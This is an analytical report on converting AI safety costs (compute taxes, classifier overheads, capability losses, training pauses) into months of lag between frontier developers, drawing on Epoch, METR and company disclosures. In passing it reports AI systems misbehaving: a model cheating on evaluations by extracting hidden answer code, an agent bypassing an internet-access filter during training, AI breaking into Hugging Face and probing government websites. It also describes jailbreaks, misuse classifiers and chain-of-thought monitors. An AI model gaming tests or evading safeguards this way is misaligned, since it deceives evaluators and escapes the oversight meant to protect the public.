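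Research compute probably grew more slowly than that, because its share of the total was smaller in 2025 than in 2024. Epoch doesn't give the 2024 share. If it was two thirds and fell to a half, 4.5-fold growth in total compute during 2025 would have meant 3.4-fold growth in research compute.

Epoch AI's *Publications* (November 2026) estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Compute could be growing faster than spending, because AI chips have delivered about 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023. If the companies got all of that improvement, OpenAI's compute would be growing 4.5-fold a year and Anthropic's sixfold. But both companies rent most of their compute, and while demand for chips exceeds supply, the owners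 have little reason to pass on the savings.

The world's supply of chips is growing more slowly than either company's spending. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, and total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to late 2026. A laboratory can outgrow the supply only by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most compute is probably used outside those labs, so they still have room to do this, but not indefinitely. A developer that started with a tenth of the world's compute and grew its share of the supply by using four times as much compute each year, while the total grew 2.6-fold, would need all of it in a little over five years.

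The table gives the lag for each of these rates. The rows that include algorithmic progress are based on the assumption that none of the gain from it depends on scale.

| G | What the rate counts | Lag from a 10% tax | Lag from a 50% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | AI chips sold worldwide | 42 days | 9.1 months |
| 3 | OpenAI's compute spending | 35 days | 7.6 months |
| 4 | OpenAI's total compute in 2024 and 2025; Anthropic's compute spending | 28 days | 6.0 months |
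| 5 | Frontier training compute | 24 days | 5.2 months |
| 15 | Training compute and threefold algorithmic progress | 14 days | 3.1 months |
| 30 | Training compute and sixfold algorithmic progress | 11 days | 2.4 months |
| 50 | Training compute and tenfold algorithmic progress | 10 days | 2.1 months |
| 100 | Training compute and twentyfold catch-up | 8 days | 1.8 months |
| 300 | Training compute and sixtyfold catch-up | 7 days | 1.5 months |

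For a taxed leader, the reasonable range is G = 5 to G = 50, which gives a lag of 10 to 24 days for a 10% tax and two to five months for a 50% tax. G = 15 is a sensible middle value. If half the algorithmic gain depends on scale, its lags become 19 days for the 10% tax and 4.1 months for the 50% tax. G = 100 can apply to a taxed follower chasing a released model. The three rates below 5 count only compute, and are most useful for estimating the lag if growth in training compute slows to those rates.

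### If the build-out slows

A taxed developer makes up for its missing compute by growing, so the same tax causes a longer lag when growth is slower. In 2025 Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that a slowdown was likely because of *lead times*, the time between starting to plan a new AI model and deploying it. Investors don't know what a much larger system will earn, so they prefer to expand in steps and see the returns from each step before paying for the next. Larger steps take longer. A developer can rent up to about $30 million of computing power almost at once. Buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year, and a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years. At $300 billion the industry would need new chip factories, which take four to five years. Edelman and Ho estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time.

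They applied this to OpenAI, which then had over $15 billion of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace its compute would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030, but longer lead times would push the date to about 2035, which means average growth of about 1.5-fold a year in dollars. Because chips also improve each year, computing power would grow 3.3-fold a year without the longer lead times and 2.3-fold with them. The slower growth would raise the lag from a 50% tax from 7 months to 10, and the lag from a 10% tax from 32 days to 47.

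Edelman and Ho expected the slowdown to affect a laboratory's total compute before its training runs, because the laboratory could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of the total. They also listed reasons they might be wrong, including that xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days and that governments could speed up construction.

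So far, growth in compute spending has sped up. OpenAI's commitment for 2026 is roughly triple what it spent on compute in 2025, compared with the 2.2-fold growth that Edelman and Ho started from. Epoch's case study of Anthropic, *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But chip sales have grown more slowly since 2023, which suggests a lower growth rate.

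If algorithmic gains depend on scale, slower compute growth would also slow algorithmic progress. In the earlier example, half of a threefold yearly algorithmic gain came from growing compute, and a 50% tax caused a lag of 4.1 months. If compute growth fell from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, the algorithmic gain would fall from threefold to about 2.4-fold, and the lag would rise to 6.3 months.

Slower growth lengthens leads as well as lags. A developer with a three-month lead at G = 5 has about 1.5 times its rival's effective compute. If G falls to 2.5 and the ratio stays the same, the lead becomes 5.3 months. A tax of one third would erase the lead in both cases, because it cuts effective compute by the same factor of 1.5. Comparing a lag calculated at a slower future growth rate with a lead measured when growth was faster would therefore make the tax look larger relative to the lead than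 it is.

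## How a loss of performance converts into months

Safety work can leave a developer with a weaker model even if it spends its whole budget on training. Converting that loss into months requires the rate at which the measured performance of the best models rises, rather than the growth rate of compute.

### Points on a capability index

The conversion is simplest for a score that rises in a straight line. Epoch AI estimates that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. The lag is the loss divided by the yearly gain:

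**Lag in days = 365 × points lost / points gained per year**

A one-point loss equals 26 days of progress. The five-point loss imagined earlier for GPT-6 Astra comes to 130 days, a little over four months. The formula has no logarithm, so each additional point lost adds the same delay.

Most of the uncertainty is in the yearly gain. Models that don't reason gained only 6 points a year, and at that rate one point is worth 61 days. The newest models may be gaining much faster than 14 points a year. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and concluded, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, identifies the index behind this figure as the ECI. If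 Anthropic had been gaining 14 points a year before the speed-up, it would now gain about 27, and a point would be worth 14 days, or 9 to 17 across the interval.

That estimate includes models Anthropic had not released, so it is more suitable for comparisons with Anthropic's best internal models than with the products its customers can buy. It is also hard to check because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the improvement.

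An average rate of progress also ignores the timing of releases. The best score stays flat between major models and then jumps, so a model two points short of the best might match last week's leader or one from six months ago. When the release dates are known, using them is safer than relying on the average.

### Shorter time horizons

Time horizons grow exponentially, which brings the logarithm back. If safety work shortens a model's horizon by a fraction h, and the frontier horizon doubles every d months, then:

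**Lag in months = d × log₂(1/(1 − h))**

If the horizon doubles every four months, a model with a 10% shorter horizon is 0.6 months behind, one with a 20% shorter horizon is 1.3 months behind, and one with a 50% shorter horizon is four months behind. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data as of 6 October 2026, gives a doubling time since 2023 of 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158. Across that interval, a 20% loss equals 33 to 51 days, so uncertainty about the doubling time adds little error.

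The horizons themselves add much more uncertainty. METR times skilled people on each task, fits a curve of the model's success rate against those times, and defines the horizon as the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR (2026) expanded its suite to 228 tasks, but only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and Metavert reports that only five take 16 hours or more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

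The table uses Metavert's figures. Its last column converts the width of each interval into months of frontier progress, at a four-month doubling.

| Model | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) | Width of the interval (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 | 2.7–10.4 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 | 3.3–13.6 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 | 3.9–11.6 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 | 3.1–12.8 | 8.2 |
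| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 | 5.3–60.6 | 14.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 17.4 | 8.5–55.1 | 10.8 |

A lag of 1.3 months is too small to detect given any of these intervals. The comparison is easier when a developer runs two versions of one model, with and without the safety measure, on the same tasks. Much of the error then cancels, because any unusually hard or easy tasks affect both versions.

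The choice of success rate can also change which model is behind. Going by time horizons at a 50% success rate, Gemini 3.1 Pro is 3.6 months behind Claude Opus 4.6. At 80%, Gemini's horizon is 90 minutes and Opus's is 70, so Opus is about a month and a half behind Gemini.

Cheating causes a worse problem. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Metavert lists the resulting horizons as about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours excluding those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR did not consider any of them robust. Going from 11 to 270 hours takes 4.6 doublings, or 18 months. If safety training stopped the cheating and changed nothing else, an evaluator who counted cheating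 as success would record an 18-month tax, while one who counted it as failure would record none.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's newest measurements, from 20 November 2026, and describes the capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that needed judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. A lag calculated from time horizons therefore applies to work that a computer can check.

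For other work the lag may be longer. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI to argue that horizons on real tasks are far shorter than METR's. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If horizons on real work doubled only every eight months, a 20% loss would mean a lag of 2.6 months.

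### Buying the performance back

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike proposes measuring the tax as the percentage of extra inference compute an aligned model needs to recover the performance it lost. This measure doesn't require a benchmark trend.

Leike's examples use *best-of-n*, which means running a model n times on a task and keeping the best answer. A developer that always needs best-of-2 uses twice the compute, so its tax is 100%. A developer that needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks has a tax of 30%, because over 100 tasks it runs 90 once and 10 four times, which is 130 runs instead of 100. Leike gets 40% by multiplying four by 10%, but this counts the first attempt as an extra, although the unaligned model would have made it too. In general, using best-of-n on a fraction f of tasks adds an overhead of f × (n − 1).

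At G = 5, the overhead formula converts a 30% overhead into a delay of 60 days, and the uncorrected 40% into 76 days. Always using best-of-2 gives a delay of 5.2 months. These figures measure a delay in capacity, meaning the time until the developer's machines can do as much work, at the same quality, as an untaxed rival's machines do now. But anyone willing to pay for the extra runs can have the full performance today.

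The extra runs delay the next model only if they take compute from research. When a developer splits its compute evenly between serving and research, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025, a 1% overhead on serving equals 1% of research compute. If the whole 30% came out of research compute, the lag at G = 5 would be 2.7 months. If the developer rented more chips instead, the lag would be close to zero.

Best-of-n works only if the model sometimes succeeds and someone can tell which answer is best. METR tested GPT-5 on tasks near its time horizon, which take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a safety measure makes the model fail a task every time, more attempts won't recover the lost performance.

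### Classifiers that guard against misuse

Anthropic has published how much compute one safety measure adds, for two generations of that measure. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, for example to obtain instructions for a chemical weapon. Anthropic's defence is a set of classifiers, separate models that check conversations and block dangerous ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), one classifier checks what the user writes and another checks the reply. Together they added 23.7% to inference compute and raised the refusal rate by 0.38% on 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai. They cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

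Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built a classifier that reads the question and reply together, because attackers had learned to disguise replies so that they looked harmless without the question. This classifier used 50% more compute than the old system. The researchers then reduced the compute with a *linear probe*, a simple calculation on numbers the guarded model has already produced internally. The probe checks every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The final system used 3.5% as much compute as the old one, which reduces the old overhead of 23.7% to about 0.8%. This is close to Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1% on traffic for its Claude Opus 4.0 model.

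Suppose the classifiers guard all of a developer's traffic, its compute is split evenly between research and serving users, and the overhead comes entirely out of research. At G = 5, the first generation of classifiers delays the developer by 61 days and the second by two. Both figures are upper limits, because a developer would normally cover some of the overhead by raising prices or buying more chips, and because a rival that runs its own classifiers is slowed too. The even split is an estimate for OpenAI, not Anthropic. The percentage overhead also depends on the model being guarded. The larger classifier uses about the same compute per token whichever model it protects, so it adds a bigger share to a small model than to Opus.

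The newer system also seems safer, though the evidence for this is weaker than for the savings. People paid to attack the old system found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. They found one in 198,000 attempts against the new system, compared with about four expected at the old rate.

### Choosing a model whose reasoning is easier to read

A reasoning model works through a problem in text called its *chain of thought*. A second model, called a monitor, can read this text for signs of cheating or deception. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) scores how well this works by multiplying the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent ones it clears. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25.

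OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tests how the monitorability score changes with model size. The researchers trained a family of models whose pretraining compute ranged over a factor of 100, and gave each the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding. They let the models reason for different lengths and compared them at equal capability. A small model that reasons for longer can match a large one that reasons briefly, and the monitor reads the small model more accurately. The paper uses "monitorability tax" in one place for the extra inference compute needed to use the small model, and in another for a small loss of capability.

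OpenAI's summary gives no figure for the lost performance or the extra compute, so a conversion has to assume both. A loss of one ECI point would be a lag of 26 days. Suppose also that the swap doubled the compute used by the company's internal AI agents, which had been a tenth of research compute. Research would then need 10% more compute for the same work, which is a lag of 22 days at G = 5. The two lags would add up to about seven weeks.

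The experiment's limits affect this calculation. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend. The capability tests resembled the training tasks, so the trade-off could differ on unfamiliar work. OpenAI also ignored the time each answer takes. Longer reasoning slows down an agent whose steps depend on one another, and adding chips does not remove that delay.

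The swap also depends on the large model running at low effort. A developer that already runs its largest model at the highest effort may have no smaller model that can match it. It would then have to accept less capability to make the reasoning easier to read.

### Safety training for reasoning models

Safety training can damage the model directly. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) further trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. They did this with each of two datasets: DirectRefusal, whose responses contain a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal, and SafeChain, whose responses contain long chains of thought. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on AIME24 (a mathematics competition), GPQA (doctoral-level science) and MATH500 (mathematics problems). The last column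 gives the percentage of harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| With SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| With DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

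DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it was before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered reasoning scores by 7.1 points on average and removed only half of the harmful answers.

These models have no ECI score, but their loss can be compared with the 22.6 points that reasoning training had added. Huang and colleagues date OpenAI's first reasoning model to September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, which performed about as well on benchmarks, to January 2025. By that measure, a follower needed about four months to match the gain from reasoning training. SafeChain erased 31% of that gain, equivalent to about five and a half weeks of progress. The loss from DirectRefusal was larger than the whole gain, so it is equivalent to more than four months.

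This conversion is crude because it applies one company's catch-up time to everyone. Results also varied a lot between models. On GPQA alone, SafeChain erased 7% of the gain that a DeepSeek model of the same size had made from reasoning training, which is equivalent to eight days of progress. It erased 89% of the gain for a third model, LIMO32B, or three and a half months. LIMO32B also gave slightly more harmful answers afterwards than before, so its loss of reasoning ability brought no improvement in safety.

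A large developer would probably lose less than this. The additional training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, after the reasoning training. DeepSeek described its own safety stage as also improving reasoning. Benchmark scores fell during OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, but the company recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining data into the later training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews newer remedies, including a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) proposes training a model on moderately difficult problems and rewarding answers that a program can verify, so that the model becomes safer without losing general ability.

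### Where the conversion fails

Dividing the loss by the yearly gain stops working when the gain is close to zero. SafeChain lowered the MATH500 score by 4.2 points. If the best models already score near 100 and gain one point a year, the formula gives a lag of more than four years, which is absurd. The rise in wrong answers, from 42 to 63 out of 500, is more informative here. On very hard tests, a score may already be zero, so a safety measure can't lower it. GDPx, a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis published in November 2026, sets AI agents long professional tasks in 11 fields. Every model scored zero in law, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*.

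An average can also hide where a loss falls. Claude Opus 5.5 came first on GDPx with 12%, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. SemiAnalysis found that safety filters had held back Opus and Astra. Astra came first when SemiAnalysis left cybersecurity, biology and alignment out of the total. Gemini led in biology, which SemiAnalysis attributed to looser filters. If all 11 fields counted equally, losing 11 points in biology would lower the average by one point. Converted into months, that point might look like a few weeks' delay, but the whole loss would fall on biologists.

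Refusals of harmless requests may not appear in any benchmark. Anthropic reports that its newer classifiers refuse 0.05% of queries, 87% less than the first generation's 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.073% for their own version of the older system, which would make the reduction only about a third. These rates are small, but the refusals are probably not spread evenly, since the probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Leike's measure does not help with these refusals, because a classifier that blocks a question will usually block it again however many times the model answers. Leike pointed out that OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 launched with stricter limits than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted, though he noted that the products also differed in other ways.

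Higher serving costs can reduce profit without delaying any model. Suppose a developer spends half its revenue on inference, leaving a 50% margin. A 23.7% overhead on inference cuts the margin to 38%, and a 1% overhead cuts it to 49.5%. The developer falls behind only if it then buys less compute for research. If it had been spending the whole margin on research compute, the larger overhead would cut that compute by 24%, and the lag would again be about two months.

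## How pauses and late starts convert into months

A six-week delay can leave a developer six weeks behind its rivals, a few days behind or, on average, level with them. The result depends mostly on whether the developer starts a training run late, halts a run already under way, or holds a finished model back from customers.

### The compute equivalent of a delay

The lag formula also works in reverse. If a developer falls m months behind, solving for s gives the share of compute it would have had to give up to fall equally far behind:

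**Equivalent tax share = 1 − G^(−m/12)**

A six-week delay, or 1.4 months, sets progress back as much as giving up 17% of compute at G = 5 and 27% at G = 15.

| Delay | G = 5 | G = 15 | G = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 3% | 5% | 7% |
| Two weeks | 6% | 10% | 14% |
| Six weeks | 17% | 27% | 36% |
| Three months | 33% | 49% | 62% |
| Six months | 55% | 74% | 86% |

A given delay is equivalent to a larger share of compute when compute grows faster, because rivals add more in each week that the developer waits.

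A delay can also be converted into a performance gap. Six weeks of frontier progress is 1.6 ECI points at 14 points a year, or about three points at the faster pace METR found inside Anthropic. If time horizons double every four months, a model six weeks behind has a horizon about 21% shorter. Differences this small are within the error of METR's measurements, so an outsider could not confirm a six-week delay by testing the models.

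A pause and a standing tax that cause the same lag provide different amounts of safety work. A six-week pause frees the research fleet for safety work once, for at most six weeks. At G = 5, a standing 17% share provides more compute than that after about six months, and keeps providing it. The pause is better for work that extra chips can't speed up, such as rebuilding the security of the machines that will hold the next model.

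These equivalents are all upper limits because they assume that nothing offsets the delay, so the developer eventually releases the same model it would have released on time.

### Halting a run

The assumption fits a halted run best. Developers save a run's state as it goes, so a halt loses little finished work. If the run then resumes on the same machines with the same method, it produces the same model, delayed by the length of the halt.

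Other work can use the GPUs during a pause. When OpenAI restricted its Astra-class models in August, other models took up about 85% of the freed GPUs, by Constantin's figures. If that work had been worth as much per GPU as the work it replaced, a two-week halt with the same reallocation would have lost about two days of progress instead of 14. It was probably worth less, or OpenAI would already have given it those GPUs.

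Machines with no other work to do cost money without producing anything. If OpenAI spends about $25 billion a year on research compute (half of its estimated commitment for 2026), leaving all of it idle would waste nearly half a billion dollars a week. A company would rarely idle everything, but restrictions on which machines may run which models could idle some of them.

### Starting a run late

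A developer that starts late can use machines that arrived while it waited. At G = 5, its fleet has 20% more computing power after six weeks. The larger fleet can finish a 90-day training run in 75 days, so the model is 27 days late instead of 42. The developer could also train for the full 90 days and get a model with 20% more training compute, six weeks late.

Training the larger model can leave the developer with no average lag. Suppose two equal developers each release a model every 180 days, and one slips by 42 days and then keeps to its new schedule. For the 42 days after its rival's release, its best model is 138 days of progress behind. Its next model benefits from 42 more days of growth than the rival's, so it is 42 days ahead until the rival's next release 138 days later. Weighted by how long each lasts, the lag and the lead cancel over a full cycle.

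The cancellation depends on the chips arriving during the wait and on the developer's methods improving on schedule. If software efficiency triples every year, six weeks of progress makes training about 13% more efficient, but only if the small experiments that find the gains continue. The cancellation also doesn't help a developer in a race that ends at some threshold. In Kokotajlo's scenario, where the first project past the threshold wins, a developer that is a generation behind for six weeks could lose for good during that time.

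Several costs can turn a late start into a lasting lag:

- Staff who move to safety work may not come back when the run starts.
- A late model earns revenue later, which leaves less money for compute.
- The developer's researchers get the new model's help later, which matters more as models do more of the research.

### Holding back a finished model

A developer that delays only a model's release can keep using the model for its own research. Its customers wait the full length of the delay, but its research may lose no time.

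The shortest hold recorded here came in February 2025, when Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make biological weapons. Anthropic tested the model for almost a week and concluded that it was less capable than feared, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg. Customers therefore got the model about a week late, the equivalent of 3% of compute at G = 5. Amodei still called the decision painful, because rivals were hurrying out their own models and Anthropic was closing a large investment round.

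Anthropic held back its Mythos model for much longer, from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote on X that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker* by Tech Trenches, a newsletter critical of Anthropic. At G = 5, delaying a product by four months is equivalent to giving up 41% of compute. Anthropic's research was delayed by much less than four months if its staff could use Mythos throughout.

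The lost sales can still slow research later, if the company buys less compute because of them.

### Delays that add up and delays that overlap

Lags from compute taxes add up, but calendar delays add up only when one has to finish before the next begins. Suppose a developer needs six weeks to secure its machines and four weeks to improve the classifiers that detect misuse. If one team does both jobs in turn before training starts, the model is ten weeks late. If two teams work at once, it is six weeks late. If the developer needs the classifiers only at release, the second team can build them while the model trains, and they add no delay.

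Project managers call the longest chain of steps that must follow one another the *critical path*. A delay to a step on this path postpones the release, while a delay to any other step does so only after its slack runs out. The critical path is the same thing as Yudkowsky's serial time. A developer can therefore do a great deal of safety work without releasing its model any later, as long as that work is off the critical path and fits within the slack.

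If each pretraining run has to wait for the machines or results of the last one, a single delay pushes back every later model. If the schedule has a few weeks of slack between runs, the slack absorbs the delay.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the year's incidents, including one OpenAI announced on 21 July, in which its AI had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Work on other models continued.

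The two-week pause was a halt, so it probably delayed the affected models by between two days and two weeks. The hold on the largest run was closer to a late start. It lasted at least ten days, from the announcement on 18 August to 28 August, and 38 days if it began when OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The pause and the hold probably overlapped, so their combined lag is closer to the longer of the two lags than to their sum. A range of a few days to five weeks covers both. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, too soon after 28 August for the held run to have contributed much, so any lag from that run would fall on a later model.

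Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that "temporary pace changes" were a good first step. He added that companies needed to use the extra time to build serious preventative controls, which he thought were still missing. Less than three weeks later OpenAI stopped training again.

On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models and resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to summer incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. On 28 September,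 OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's list.

The pause didn't apply to work on less capable models. But because it included inference with tools, OpenAI also lost much of its best models' help with research, which a developer normally keeps when it only delays a release. OpenAI therefore lost more progress per week in this pause than in the August one.

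The length of the pause is the main uncertainty, since OpenAI set a condition for resuming instead of a date. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), thought that safety problems had slowed OpenAI this autumn by about as much as Anthropic's six weeks, but gave no calculation. A two-week pause, partly filled with other work, would have caused a lag of one to two weeks, and a full six-week halt up to six. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident, and Google began releasing its Gemini 4 models to a wider public in mid-October.

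### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He wrote that the delay was meant to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. In September, he had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow the growth of capabilities so that work on risks could keep up.

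Anthropic had told investors about the delay earlier, in the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling its shares to the public. It said it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month", as Tech Trenches points out. It also warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

Anthropic is using the time to set up computing systems that better protect model weights and to move technical staff to safety and security, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that more than 100 people are moving from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, joining dozens who had already moved indefinitely. If any of them stay in safety work after January, their absence will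 continue to slow Anthropic's capability research beyond the six weeks.

After deciding on the delay, Anthropic still released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and kept selling its existing models. In a footnote that Rojas quotes, Amodei wrote that smaller-scale internal research would "make up some (but far from all) of the delay".

If Anthropic makes up less than half of a six-week delay, its next model will be three to six weeks late. The larger fleet alone could reduce the delay to about four weeks, if Anthropic used it to train the same model faster. But the initial delay will be at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if its progress on safety is unsatisfactory by January. A delay from the start of November to the end of January would last 13 weeks.

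Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a much smaller figure from the AI Futures Project, the AI forecasting group where he works. In its model, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. He expects a larger effect if Anthropic kept up another measure in the essay, which is to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on its successors.

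Amodei and Lifland were measuring different things. A model can be released a month late while the capabilities that depend on several further generations arrive almost on schedule, as in the example of the two developers with staggered releases. Lifland's figure comes from a forecasting model with many uncertain inputs. Amodei knows Anthropic's schedule, but he has a reason to present the delay as a sacrifice. A reasonable range for the lasting lag is a few days to three weeks, and the upper end is more likely if the staff don't return to their old teams.

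Only Anthropic knows whether the delay is real. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company saw the November date or will see the run begin, but argues that something did move, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, a reader called Archimedes suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent these weeks on their later training anyway, which would make the lag close to zero. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement.

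The lost revenue probably won't slow Anthropic's purchases of compute soon. The company raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That would pay for about two years of compute at its spending rate in the third quarter of 2026, or less than one year if spending keeps quadrupling annually. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but Tech Trenches reports that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought the delay would cost.

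Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better, and limited the internal use of one frontier model while it runs more tests. Amodei called the setbacks in launching models "costly delays". The release pause holds back products and should slow research little, but the limit on internal use could slow research directly because Anthropic's staff can't make full use of the model.

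Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), from the partisan site Freedom Bunker. Google says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on a coding index. Google must have trained these models largely before Anthropic's planned start in November, so their release isn't evidence of the delay's effect. That effect won't be visible until 2027, when Anthropic's next model would have been due.

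Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But if OpenAI's autumn pauses also delayed it by about six weeks, Anthropic and OpenAI are as far apart as before, and both have lost ground to Google.

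## Whether the gap stays fixed or grows when research is taxed

Most of the lags so far were calculated on the assumption that a taxed developer's methods improve as fast as its rival's. But developers find many of their methods by running experiments, and a tax on research compute leaves less compute for experiments. The taxed developer may then fall behind in methods as well as in compute.

Economists who study growth distinguish between level effects and growth effects. A *level effect* sets a developer back by a fixed amount, such as 24 days, after which it progresses as fast as before. A *growth effect* slows the developer's progress, so the lag gets longer every year. For example, a developer that progresses 10% more slowly than its rival falls about five weeks behind in the first year and another five in the second. Even a small tax eventually uses up any lead if it has a growth effect.

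### When compute drives research

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the link between research compute and progress. They write A for the gain from algorithmic progress, C for training compute and E for the compute used in experiments:

**Time horizon = F(A × C)**

**dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

In the first equation, the time horizon is a function F of effective compute. The second gives the speed at which algorithms improve. The exponent λ sets how much running more experiments increases that speed. Doubling the experiments doubles the speed if λ is 1 and raises it by 41% if λ is 0.5. The exponent β sets how much harder new improvements become to find as A rises.

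Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If experimental compute stopped growing, A would keep rising but its growth rate would fall towards zero, so algorithms can improve at a steady rate only if compute grows too. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms then grow λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. If algorithms improve threefold a year while compute grows fivefold, λ/β is ln 3 / ln 5, or 0.68.

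Time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. Under the model, this implies that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of time horizons. It also implies that F is a power law, so with algorithms held fixed, a plot of time horizon against training compute should be a straight line on log-log axes, with the same slope for every family of models.

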